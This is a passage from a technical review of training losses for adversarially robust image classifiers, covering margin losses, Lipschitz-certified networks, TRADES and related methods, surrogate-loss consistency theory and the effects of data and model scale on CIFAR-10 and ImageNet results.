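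### Which parts of these methods matter

DyART differs from Elsayed and colleagues' simpler loss in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to separate the effects of these differences by adding one component at a time to the simpler loss. The components were a warm-up (a period of ordinary training before the margin term starts), the exponential cost, a distance measured with FAB instead of the straight-line estimate, and the smooth boundary. Brooks and colleagues simplified Elsayed and colleagues' loss by using only the input layer and only the strongest wrong class, and trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in each case.

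For every variant, they searched over settings such as the learning rate, then kept the network with the best clean accuracy and the one with the best accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. The table gives results for the second network, in per cent at 8/255. λ is the weight of the margin term.

| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
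| Straight-line estimate | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With warm-up | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB and smooth boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

A loss that needs little more computation than cross-entropy appears to reach 49% robust accuracy, higher than DyART's, but AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for practically every image. Selecting the network with the best score under one attack probably contributed to this discrepancy, since such a search favors any setting that makes the attack fail.

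Brooks and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the warm-up and the exponential cost improve robustness, but all their evidence for this comes from the attack that failed. Even under that attack, the exponential cost made no difference at λ = 25, and the jump to 49.26% came with the larger weight.

Their other main conclusion is that an accurate gradient of the margin matters more than an accurate measurement of it. This fits the algebra above and the results for the variants with FAB, which measured the distance better but gained nothing. The table doesn't test the conclusion cleanly, though, because no variant has all of DyART's other components without its gradient. The DyART network with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, scored 18.77% under Auto-PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack, so even training with the exact gradient can produce a network with almost no robustness if the other settings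 are wrong.

### When a logit margin is a guarantee

MMA and DyART both search for the boundary, and a search can miss a closer point. A bound on the slope removes the need to search, by the rule from the first section: if the logit vector's slope in the L2 norm is at most L, no change shorter than

logit margin / (√2 · L)

can alter the predicted class, as Tsuzuku and colleagues proved.

A network with L = 1 might give the cat photograph logits of 0.9 for cat, 0.2 for dog and −0.4 for truck, so the margin is 0.7. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the cat logit by 0.35 and raises the dog logit by 0.35, which moves the logit vector by √(0.35² + 0.35²), or 0.495. Since the logits can't move farther than the image does, the image has to change by at least 0.495. The formula gives the same answer, 0.7 / 1.414. Researchers call this guaranteed distance the certified radius.

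This guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, but it is specific to the norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount gives an L2 distance about 55 times that amount, so an L2 radius of 0.495 covers L∞ changes only up to 0.009, or a little over 2/255. Covering L∞ changes up to 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74.

A network's certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LiST* (2026) states that the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack. The two can be close. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST network, trained for provable robustness by a different method, with a verified accuracy of 93.32% in L∞ at 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.6 percentage points.

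L has to bound the network's slope over the whole input space, so it is pessimistic if the network is steep only far from any real image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead computes a bound valid within a chosen distance of one image. The certified radius is then the smaller of that distance and the formula's result. In its tests on MNIST, a robustly trained network had smaller local slopes than an ordinary one at every distance, and attacks on the robust network succeeded less often.

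### Putting the slope into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues turned the guarantee into a training method called Lipschitz-margin training. The user picks a desired radius c, and the method adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's before computing cross-entropy. In the example above, with c = 0.5, the logit for "dog" rises from 0.2 to 0.907, just above the 0.9 for "cat", so the loss treats the image as narrowly misclassified. Training can correct this by widening the margin or by lowering L. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't help, because L grows tenfold and so does the added amount.

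L here is an upper limit, calculated layer by layer. For each linear layer, the program keeps a trial input and repeatedly adjusts it towards the direction that the layer stretches most. Because the weights change slowly during training, one adjustment per weight update is enough. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

Lipschitz-margin training made the network smoother and also tightened this limit, reducing its looseness from the factor of about 40 mentioned earlier to 1.42. In a small network for 28 × 28 images, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median distance of 0.97 at which an attack found adversarial examples for the ordinary network.

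A distance of 1.02 corresponds to only 0.036 in the L∞ norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a slower method by Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of images at an L∞ distance of 0.1 on the same architecture.

Larger networks were harder to certify, and the median certified radius for a 16-layer wide network on SVHN was only 0.029. Its accuracy under a Carlini and Wagner attack at an L2 distance of 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for a network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Two earlier methods that limited the slope of individual layers did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and can undo a limit on the layer's weights. The attack used 100 steps and no restarts, so the 55.1% may be too high, but the certified radii don't depend on the attack.

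Lipschitz-margin training uses only clean images, like most of the losses in the earlier sections, but it includes the slope term that they lack.

### Trading accuracy for radius

A more drastic option is to build the network so that its slope cannot exceed 1. Each layer uses a weight matrix that preserves lengths and an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting some of them to zero. Certifying an input then takes one ordinary forward pass, an advantage that Brau and colleagues emphasise in their review of ten years of such networks.

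Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a network's slope to 1 doesn't restrict its decision boundary. Dividing any network with a finite slope L by L gives a function of slope 1 that makes the same decision on every image. To demonstrate this flexibility, they trained a slope-1 network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

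In an ordinary network, cross-entropy can approach zero only if L grows without limit. Béthune and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where the size of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Fixing the slope at 1 keeps the logits from growing freely, so the loss has an attainable minimum, whose location depends on a setting that most people don't adjust.

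The loss multiplies the logits by a temperature τ, whereas defensive distillation divides them by it. With two classes, the network has a single output f, positive for one class and negative for the other, and |f| is itself a certified radius. Suppose one image is classified correctly with a radius of 0.5 and another is misclassified with a radius of 0.1. At τ = 1, cross-entropy pushes on them with strengths of 0.38 and 0.52, so much of the training effort goes into enlarging a radius that is already large enough. At τ = 20, the strengths are 0.00005 and 0.88, so nearly all the effort goes into correcting the mistake. Raising the temperature therefore favours accuracy over large radii.

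The margin m in the hinge loss max(0, m − f), written here for an image of the positive class, offers the same choice. An image stops contributing to the loss once its radius reaches m. Because f changes by at most the distance between two images, images of opposite classes can both have radius m only if they are at least 2m apart. If m is too large for the data, training can bring some images to radius m only by leaving others below it.

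At very low temperature, training maximises the average radius, with the radii of misclassified inputs counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can misclassify almost half of its inputs even when the classes don't overlap. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, however, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Béthune and colleagues argue that slope-1 networks have a poor reputation for accuracy partly because of the default τ = 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the same control to networks that label every pixel of an image.

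In the ideal slope-1 classifier, |f| equals the distance to the decision boundary and the gradient points straight at it, so an attacker can find the nearest adversarial example in one step. Because attacks are this easy to compute, the network is robust only to the extent that the boundary is far from the input.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LiST* argues that a hard limit on a network's slope often prevents it from producing margins large enough to certify. Even so, the strongest results come from networks with such a limit. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales them up to a billion parameters, reports the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at L2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, except on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where AOL, a 2022 network by Prach and Lampert, holds the record at 49.0%.

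Some of the networks in *LipNeXt*'s comparison are below, with certified accuracy in per cent. SOC is by Singla and Feizi (2021), SLL by Araujo and colleagues (2023) and BRONet by Lai and colleagues (2025).

| Network | Test set | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | CIFAR-100 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
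| BRONet | Tiny ImageNet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |

*LipNeXt* exceeds every figure in the table except AOL's 49.0%, so its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is above 64% at 36/255 and above 56% at 72/255. AOL classifies fewer clean images correctly than SOC, but its certified accuracy is 13 points higher at the largest budget, which shows the trade-off between accuracy and radius.

These budgets (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 in decimals) are all below the usual L2 budget of 0.5, at which MMA kept 66.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. Brau and colleagues say the gap between certified and measured robustness is narrowing, but adversarially trained networks still score much higher, although their scores are upper bounds on robustness, not guarantees. None of these certificates comes close to covering an L∞ change of 8/255, the setting in which most of the losses in the earlier sections failed.

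## Changing the loss inside adversarial training

Adversarial training evaluates the loss at attacked images, which closes the main loophole in losses that use only clean ones. A linear classifier with two classes shows why. Let m be its logit margin at an image and K its slope in the L∞ norm. The strongest attack within a budget of ε lowers the margin by exactly εK, so cross-entropy at the attacked image is

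loss = log( 1 + exp( −(m − εK) ) )

Feng and Paudice (2026) analyse training with this loss in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. For the cat photograph in the first section, with a margin of 2, a slope of 100 and a budget of 8/255, the loss is 1.42. Multiplying all the logits by ten reduces the loss on the clean image almost to zero but raises the loss on the attacked image to 11.4, because that image is on the wrong side of the boundary and the classifier is now more confident in its mistake. Halving the slope instead lowers the loss to 0.50. The loss already depends on the slope through the attack, so it doesn't need a separate slope term.

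In a deep network, PGD only approximates the worst case, but the same pressure applies, so a new loss has much less to fix here than in training on clean images. It might still help by changing which images get the most weight or how training balances clean accuracy against robustness. It might also do harm by masking gradients, which weakens both the attacks that generate the training examples and those that test the finished network.

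### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from a simple identity. The share of images that a network gets wrong under attack is the share it gets wrong anyway, plus the share it gets right but which have a decision boundary within the budget. TRADES has one term for each:

loss = cross-entropy at x + β · max over allowed x′ of Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x′) )

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities at x′ differ from those at x and is zero when they are identical. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing has a similar penalty, but TRADES compares probabilities instead of logits, and its training attack maximises the penalty. The penalty does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

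The table gives Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results, in per cent, for TRADES and some other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for TRADES, where it is 0.031. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
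| Ordinary, Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 53.29 | 49.25 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | WRN-34-20 | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Triplet loss | WRN-34-10 | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | WRN-28-10 | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |

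TRADES is nine points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. The loss may not account for all nine, because the first three rows all use ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy and still span more than nine points. The third network is by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who found that accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then declines. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, they argue that stopping near the peak matches the gains of nearly every algorithmic improvement published up to then. Their network is twice as wide as the TRADES one, so the comparison isn't exact. But when Xu and colleagues used one architecture for both TRADES and ordinary adversarial training, as the previous section reported, TRADES led by only 1.1 points under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

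The last two rows are a warning that adversarial training doesn't rule out gradient masking. Both methods generate their training attacks by moving an image's features instead of raising cross-entropy. Their reported accuracies were far above that of TRADES, but AutoAttack lowered them by 24 and 32 points. In both cases, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy did, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

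### Triplets, angles and one-versus-the-rest

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, bring the idea of compact classes into adversarial training. Their triplet loss compares an attacked image x′ with a clean image x⁺ of the same class and a clean image x⁻ of another class:

max( 0, D(x′, x⁺) − D(x′, x⁻) + a )

D is a distance based on the angle between the two images' features, and a is the margin by which the wrong-class image has to be farther away. Training adds this loss to cross-entropy on the attacked images, along with a small penalty on the size of the features. The loss pulls the features of an attacked cat image towards those of clean cat images, so it depends on how far the attack has moved the features, which a triplet loss on clean images does not measure.

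The result held up fairly well, falling from a reported 50.03% to 47.41%. That is 3.4 points above Mądry and colleagues' network with the same architecture, though clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. But it is below the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table. Careful reruns of the baseline differ by more than the 3.4-point gain, so the gain is weak evidence that the loss improves robustness.

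Hypersphere embedding deals with scale instead. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020), Pang and several co-authors of the Max-Mahalanobis work rescale the features and each class's weight vector to length 1. The logit for class i then depends only on the angle θᵢ between them, and the training loss is

−log [ exp( s(cos θₜ − m) ) / ( exp( s(cos θₜ − m) ) + Σᵢ≠ₜ exp( s · cos θᵢ ) ) ]

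where s is a fixed scale and m is a margin that the true class has to overcome. No logit can exceed s at test time, so training can't lower the loss just by enlarging the features or weights. Angles can still change abruptly when the pixels change slightly, and only the attacked images discourage that. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based mainly on AutoAttack, lists a WRN-34-20 trained this way with 85.14% clean and 53.74% robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter's early-stopped network, with the same architecture and plain cross-entropy, has 85.34% and 53.42%.

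Another group of methods gives extra weight to images near the decision boundary. Several of them did well under PGD and badly under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues, in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, trace this to small logit margins. In their experiments, the weighting did not enlarge the margins of the important images but shrank those of the others. Their remedy is to use a different loss for the images with small margins:

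log( 1 + exp(−zₜ) ) + Σᵢ≠ₜ log( 1 + exp(zᵢ) )

A one-versus-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With softmax cross-entropy, the gradient on each wrong logit shrinks as the probability of the true class rises. With the one-versus-the-rest loss, it depends only on that logit. At logits of 3 for cat (the true class), 1 for dog and 0 for truck, a small gradient step on the logits widens the gap between cat and dog nearly three times as fast as cross-entropy does. Training still uses cross-entropy for images with comfortable margins. Kanai and colleagues report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than with the weighting methods. Earlier sections explained that larger logit margins are not a goal in themselves, but they matter at attacked images, where a positive margin means that the attack has failed.

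### The Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial examples

Networks trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss on clean images alone had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues also combined the loss with adversarial training, generating the training examples with ten steps of targeted or untargeted PGD at 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracies for their 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

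| Loss | Training images | Gradient computations per update | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Clean | 1 | 92.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Clean | 1 | 92.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Cross-entropy | Targeted attacks | 11 | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Targeted attacks | 11 | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Untargeted attacks | 11 | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
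| Max-Mahalanobis | Untargeted attacks | 11 | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

The new loss adds 1.1 points at 8/255 with untargeted training attacks and 5.7 with targeted ones. With targeted training attacks at 16/255 it adds 29, which is suspiciously large. Doubling the budget lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 32 points and the Max-Mahalanobis network's by only 8. At 16/255, a targeted attack left the Max-Mahalanobis network with 44.7% accuracy, slightly less than the untargeted attack did, although untargeted attacks should be easier. The same reversal appeared when Pang and colleagues trained on clean images, and the likely cause is again the untargeted attack's inconsistent loss.

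Carlini and Wagner's attack, which did not have that fault, also needed larger changes to the input to fool models trained with the new loss. The average L2 distance rose from 0.63 to 0.85 when training used targeted attacks, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 when it used untargeted ones.

Croce and Hein tested a network for which Pang and colleagues had reported 55.0% robust accuracy, and found 43.48% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 57.07% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 49.73% under Square Attack and 43.50% under the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, again beat a gradient attack on cross-entropy, so the large gaps between logits that hid the clean-trained network's weakness seem to have persisted after adversarial training.

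The result is close to the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but that network is much wider and its clean accuracy is six points higher. The fair comparison would be with the 32-layer network trained adversarially with cross-entropy, which scored 53.9% under PGD, but neither paper gives an AutoAttack figure for it. If it lost three points under AutoAttack, as Mądry and colleagues' network did, it would score around 51%, and the new loss would have made the network less robust. That is a guess, since the drop varies between networks. The original attacks did miss adversarial examples worth over 11 points of accuracy, many times the 1.1-point advantage in the table.

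### A weak baseline

Li and colleagues tested whether their probabilistically compact loss, with its logit penalty, improves adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they trained with batches that were half clean and half attacked, using five PGD steps and attack budgets of up to 0.1. At a test budget of 0.04, accuracy under PGD was 11.4% with cross-entropy and 33.7% with the new loss.

The improvement looks large because the baseline is poor. Ding and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network kept 46.47% accuracy at 8/255 and 12.33% at 16/255. Linear interpolation between those results gives about 37% at a budget of 0.04, or 10.2/255. The architectures differ, but a competent baseline would probably have matched or beaten the 33.7%. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline did worse than their own network with no adversarial training, which had 27.6%. Carlini and Wagner's attack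 reduced the baseline's accuracy to zero, and BIM, usually a slightly weaker attack than PGD, reduced it to 17.3%.

The query-based attack SPSA was a weak test of robustness. At a budget of 0.3, large enough to ruin most photographs, it left the combined method with 39.6% accuracy, more than PGD left at a budget of 0.04. Under the same SPSA attack, the new loss without adversarial training scored 45.3%. The combined method's lower score is better explained by the attack failing than by adversarial training making the network less robust.

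On the grey-scale sets, Li and colleagues generated the training examples with single-step FGSM. On MNIST, the baseline kept 3.2% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, and the combined method kept 72.3%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which they trained on many-step attacks with ordinary cross-entropy, kept 88.50% under the much stronger AutoAttack. Under PGD on KMNIST, Li and colleagues' loss alone kept 33.2% and FGSM adversarial training kept 37.2%, although they write that their loss alone outperforms FGSM adversarial training on the grey-scale sets.

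Guided complement entropy did worse in the same tests. On KMNIST, adding it to adversarial training cut accuracy under PGD from 37.2% to 0.5%. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 3.2% to 26.8%, still far below what ordinary training on many-step attacks achieves.

The probabilistically compact loss may not suit adversarial training, because it gives almost no weight to images on which the network is confidently wrong. Ignoring such images may make sense when they are mislabelled, but in adversarial training they are the most successful attacks.

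### The cost of adversarial examples

Training takes almost the same amount of computation with either loss. For each weight update, Pang and colleagues' ten-step attack takes ten gradient computations, and the update takes one more. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points with either loss. It also lowered accuracy on randomly rotated images, from 83.5% to 76.0% with cross-entropy and targeted attacks, and from 87.2% to 75.2% with the Max-Mahalanobis loss. But it raised accuracy on images with random noise, from 52.0% to 82.2% with cross-entropy and from 69.3% to 83.5% with the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

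Fast adversarial training is a better baseline for the compute used by clean-image losses than the many-step version their designers usually choose. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point, so each update takes two gradient computations. Its 18-layer network has 83.34% clean accuracy and kept 43.21% in Croce and Hein's evaluation, about the same as the Max-Mahalanobis network that needed eleven gradient computations per update. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack, and kept 41.47% on a wider network. The single-step version can collapse through catastrophic overfitting, so it needs monitoring. Even so, a loss that uses only clean images saves just one gradient computation per update over single-step training, and the best-known examples had near-zero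 accuracy under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training can also make slower progress per update. Feng and Paudice prove that this can happen even with a linear classifier. For any number of steps, there is a dataset that the classifier could classify robustly, but on which gradient descent still leaves the loss above a fixed positive amount. The loss on that dataset also keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. In ordinary training of the same classifier with large steps, the loss falls at every step after some point.

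### Which losses can stand in for robust error

The goal of adversarial training is to reduce robust error, the share of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong prediction. Robust error counts whole mistakes and gives no useful gradient, so training uses a substitute such as cross-entropy. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, asks when bringing the substitute close to its minimum also brings robust error close to its minimum. Many familiar losses don't guarantee this.

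The trouble comes from ambiguous images. Suppose an image is so blurred that people call it a cat half the time and a dog the other half. A classifier answers "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. No classifier can be right more than half the time on this image, and a classifier that gives the same answer for every perturbation within the budget is wrong half the time. If an attacker can flip the answer, the classifier is wrong every time, because the attacker sees the label before choosing which way to push the score.

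Now compare two classifiers under the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes:

- The steady one has a score of 0.1 at every point within the budget. Its average loss over the two labels is 0.6944 and its robust error is 50%.
- The fragile one has scores that range from −0.001 to 0.001 within the budget. Its worst-case loss is 0.6936 for either label and its robust error is 100%.

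The fragile classifier has a lower loss than the steady one because the loss function is convex. Compared with a score of zero, being wrong raises the steady classifier's loss more than being right lowers it. The best policy on an ambiguous image is therefore to keep the score near zero, where a tiny change alters the answer. A score of exactly zero gives the lowest possible loss, 0.6931, so a classifier can come arbitrarily close to the optimum and still fail on every attack.

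Zhong proves that this happens for every convex, non-increasing margin loss, under mild conditions on the set of classifiers. No general guarantee can keep robust error within less than 50 percentage points of its minimum, however small the excess loss. The sigmoid loss, which isn't convex, fails in the same way.

The ρ-margin loss passes the test:

loss = 1 if the margin is below 0, 1 − margin/ρ between 0 and ρ, and 0 above ρ

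A mistake has a loss of 1 however confident the classifier is. The fragile classifier now has a loss of 1 for either label. A steady one with a score of at least ρ has a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, which averages to ½. For linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, Zhong shows that the excess robust error is then at most a constant times the excess loss, apart from a term for what the chosen class of classifiers cannot represent.

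How much the negative theorem matters depends on how many images are ambiguous. If the likelier label at every input has a probability of at least ½ + β, even the hinge loss has a guarantee, with a factor of (1 + 2β)/(4β). The factor is 1 when there is no ambiguity (β = ½) and 5.5 when the likelier label can have a probability as low as 55%. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have an obvious label, and adversarial training with cross-entropy works, so the theorem is no reason to abandon cross-entropy. It matters more where experts often disagree about the label.

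Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, set a stricter test by asking which losses always rank networks in the same order as robust accuracy when both are measured in the worst case. Only the error count passes, though it may be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that can depend on the label. Any loss that distinguishes narrowly correct predictions from comfortably correct ones fails, including cross-entropy, the hinge and DLR. The result holds for the usual budget for each image and for budgets that an attacker can divide unevenly between images.

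The disagreement between cross-entropy and classification error can be extreme even when no label is ambiguous. Suppose two networks classify the same 100 images into two classes, with margins measured under the strongest attack. One gets all 100 right by a margin of 0.001, so its average cross-entropy is 0.693. The other gets 99 wrong by 0.001 and one right with near certainty, so its average is 0.687. The second network has the lower loss, although its robust accuracy is 1% and the first network's is 100%. These networks are contrived, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks where, under their attacks, the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error.

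Cross-entropy can therefore work well as a training loss even when it is a poor measure for choosing between trained networks. Researchers who save several versions of a network during training should compare them by accuracy under attack rather than by adversarial loss.

### A loss built from the theory

The ρ-margin loss is awkward to train with because it is flat wherever the network is wrong, so the images that most need correcting give no gradient. Zhong therefore minimises a smoother loss that lies above a version of it for many classes:

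loss = ℓ( z(x)/ρ ) + ν · max over allowed x′ of ‖ G(x′) − G(x) ‖

Here ℓ is a classification loss on the clean image, from a family that includes cross-entropy, and G is the list of gaps between the true class's logit and each of the others. The maximum is the farthest an attacker can move those gaps within the budget, which is very nearly the quantity missing from the clean losses. Finding it requires an attack at every update, so training takes about as much compute as TRADES.

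Zhong compared the new loss with TRADES, following the training recipe of Gowal and colleagues (2020). The figures are percentages averaged over three runs, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Test set | Network | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | New loss, clean | New loss, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 84.33 | 55.19 | 84.50 | 55.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | 85.21 | 56.70 | 85.59 | 57.41 |
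| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 85.34 | 57.05 | 86.16 | 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 60.56 | 29.93 | 63.10 | 31.05 |
| SVHN | WRN-34-20 | 93.03 | 57.84 | 93.98 | 58.13 |

The gains are small but consistent, and clean accuracy also improves, which is unusual. This is better evidence than most new losses have, because the baseline is strong and both methods use the same training recipe. Under 40 steps of PGD on the logit margin, the gains were between 1.4 and 2.4 points, so AutoAttack removed about half of the advantage on CIFAR-10 and most of it on SVHN.

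The theory deserves less credit for the results in the table than it might seem, because its guarantee doesn't cover the loss used to train those networks. The proof that the new loss lies above the ρ-margin version requires ν to be at least √(k − 1)/ρ for k classes. With ρ = 1, the minimum ν is 3 for CIFAR-10 and about 10 for CIFAR-100, but Zhong set both ρ and ν to 1 in the experiments.

### Soft targets

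While attacks still succeed, a network trained on attacked images cannot lower its loss just by enlarging its logits. Once it resists the attacks, larger logits lower the loss again. Feng and Paudice prove this for a linear classifier on data that it can separate robustly. The weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, while their direction converges to the one with the largest robust margin, so the logits keep growing even after the decisions have almost stopped changing.

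Soft targets remove that incentive. In adversarial distillation, a robust "teacher" network supplies probabilities for the clean image, and a student learns to reproduce them on the attacked image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show that this is the same as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

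student's probability at x′ − teacher's probability at x

which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.80, "dog" 0.15 and "truck" 0.05, the ideal logit gaps are log(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 and log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. Anything larger raises the loss. Label smoothing also sets a finite target, but it gives dog and truck the same one, whereas a teacher can indicate that this particular cat looks more like a dog. TRADES resembles distillation in which the network is its own teacher, though it also trains on the true labels and adjusts the probabilities on both sides of the comparison.

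The robustness still has to come from the attacked images, and the teacher must be robust to begin with.

Melis and colleagues combine distillation with interval bound propagation to train networks with provable robustness. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values each pixel can have within the budget and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Cross-entropy on the worst logits in that range is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses a lower bound. Their loss is a weighted average of the distillation term and this upper bound. In their tests, matching the teacher's logits gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching its features.

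### Loss, data and model size

In a rough comparison of the CIFAR-10 results above, enlarging the network improved robustness more than changing the loss. The new loss in Zhong's experiments added 0.6 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Moving from WRN-28-10 to the much larger WRN-70-16, both trained with TRADES, added 1.9 points.

Extra data helped far more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, by Gowal and colleagues, reports 57.20% without it and 65.88% with additional unlabelled photographs, a gain of 8.7 points. In Croce and Hein's slightly earlier evaluation, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was also trained with extra unlabelled images. This WRN-28-10, by Carmon and colleagues (2019), scored 59.53%, higher than every network in Zhong's table, including much larger ones with a newer recipe and a newer loss. These comparisons don't fully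 separate the causes, because larger networks make better use of extra data, but the order of importance is clear enough.

Later records also came from changes other than the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Its best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised robust accuracy to 75.28% by changing the trained network's activations to suppress small variations around their average.

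On ImageNet, where the usual L∞ budget is 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 27.6% accuracy under attack in Croce and Hein's evaluation. *MeanSparse* reported 62.12% for a large transformer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached about 71% with an even larger transformer trained on about a billion web images.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computing power is used. They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.
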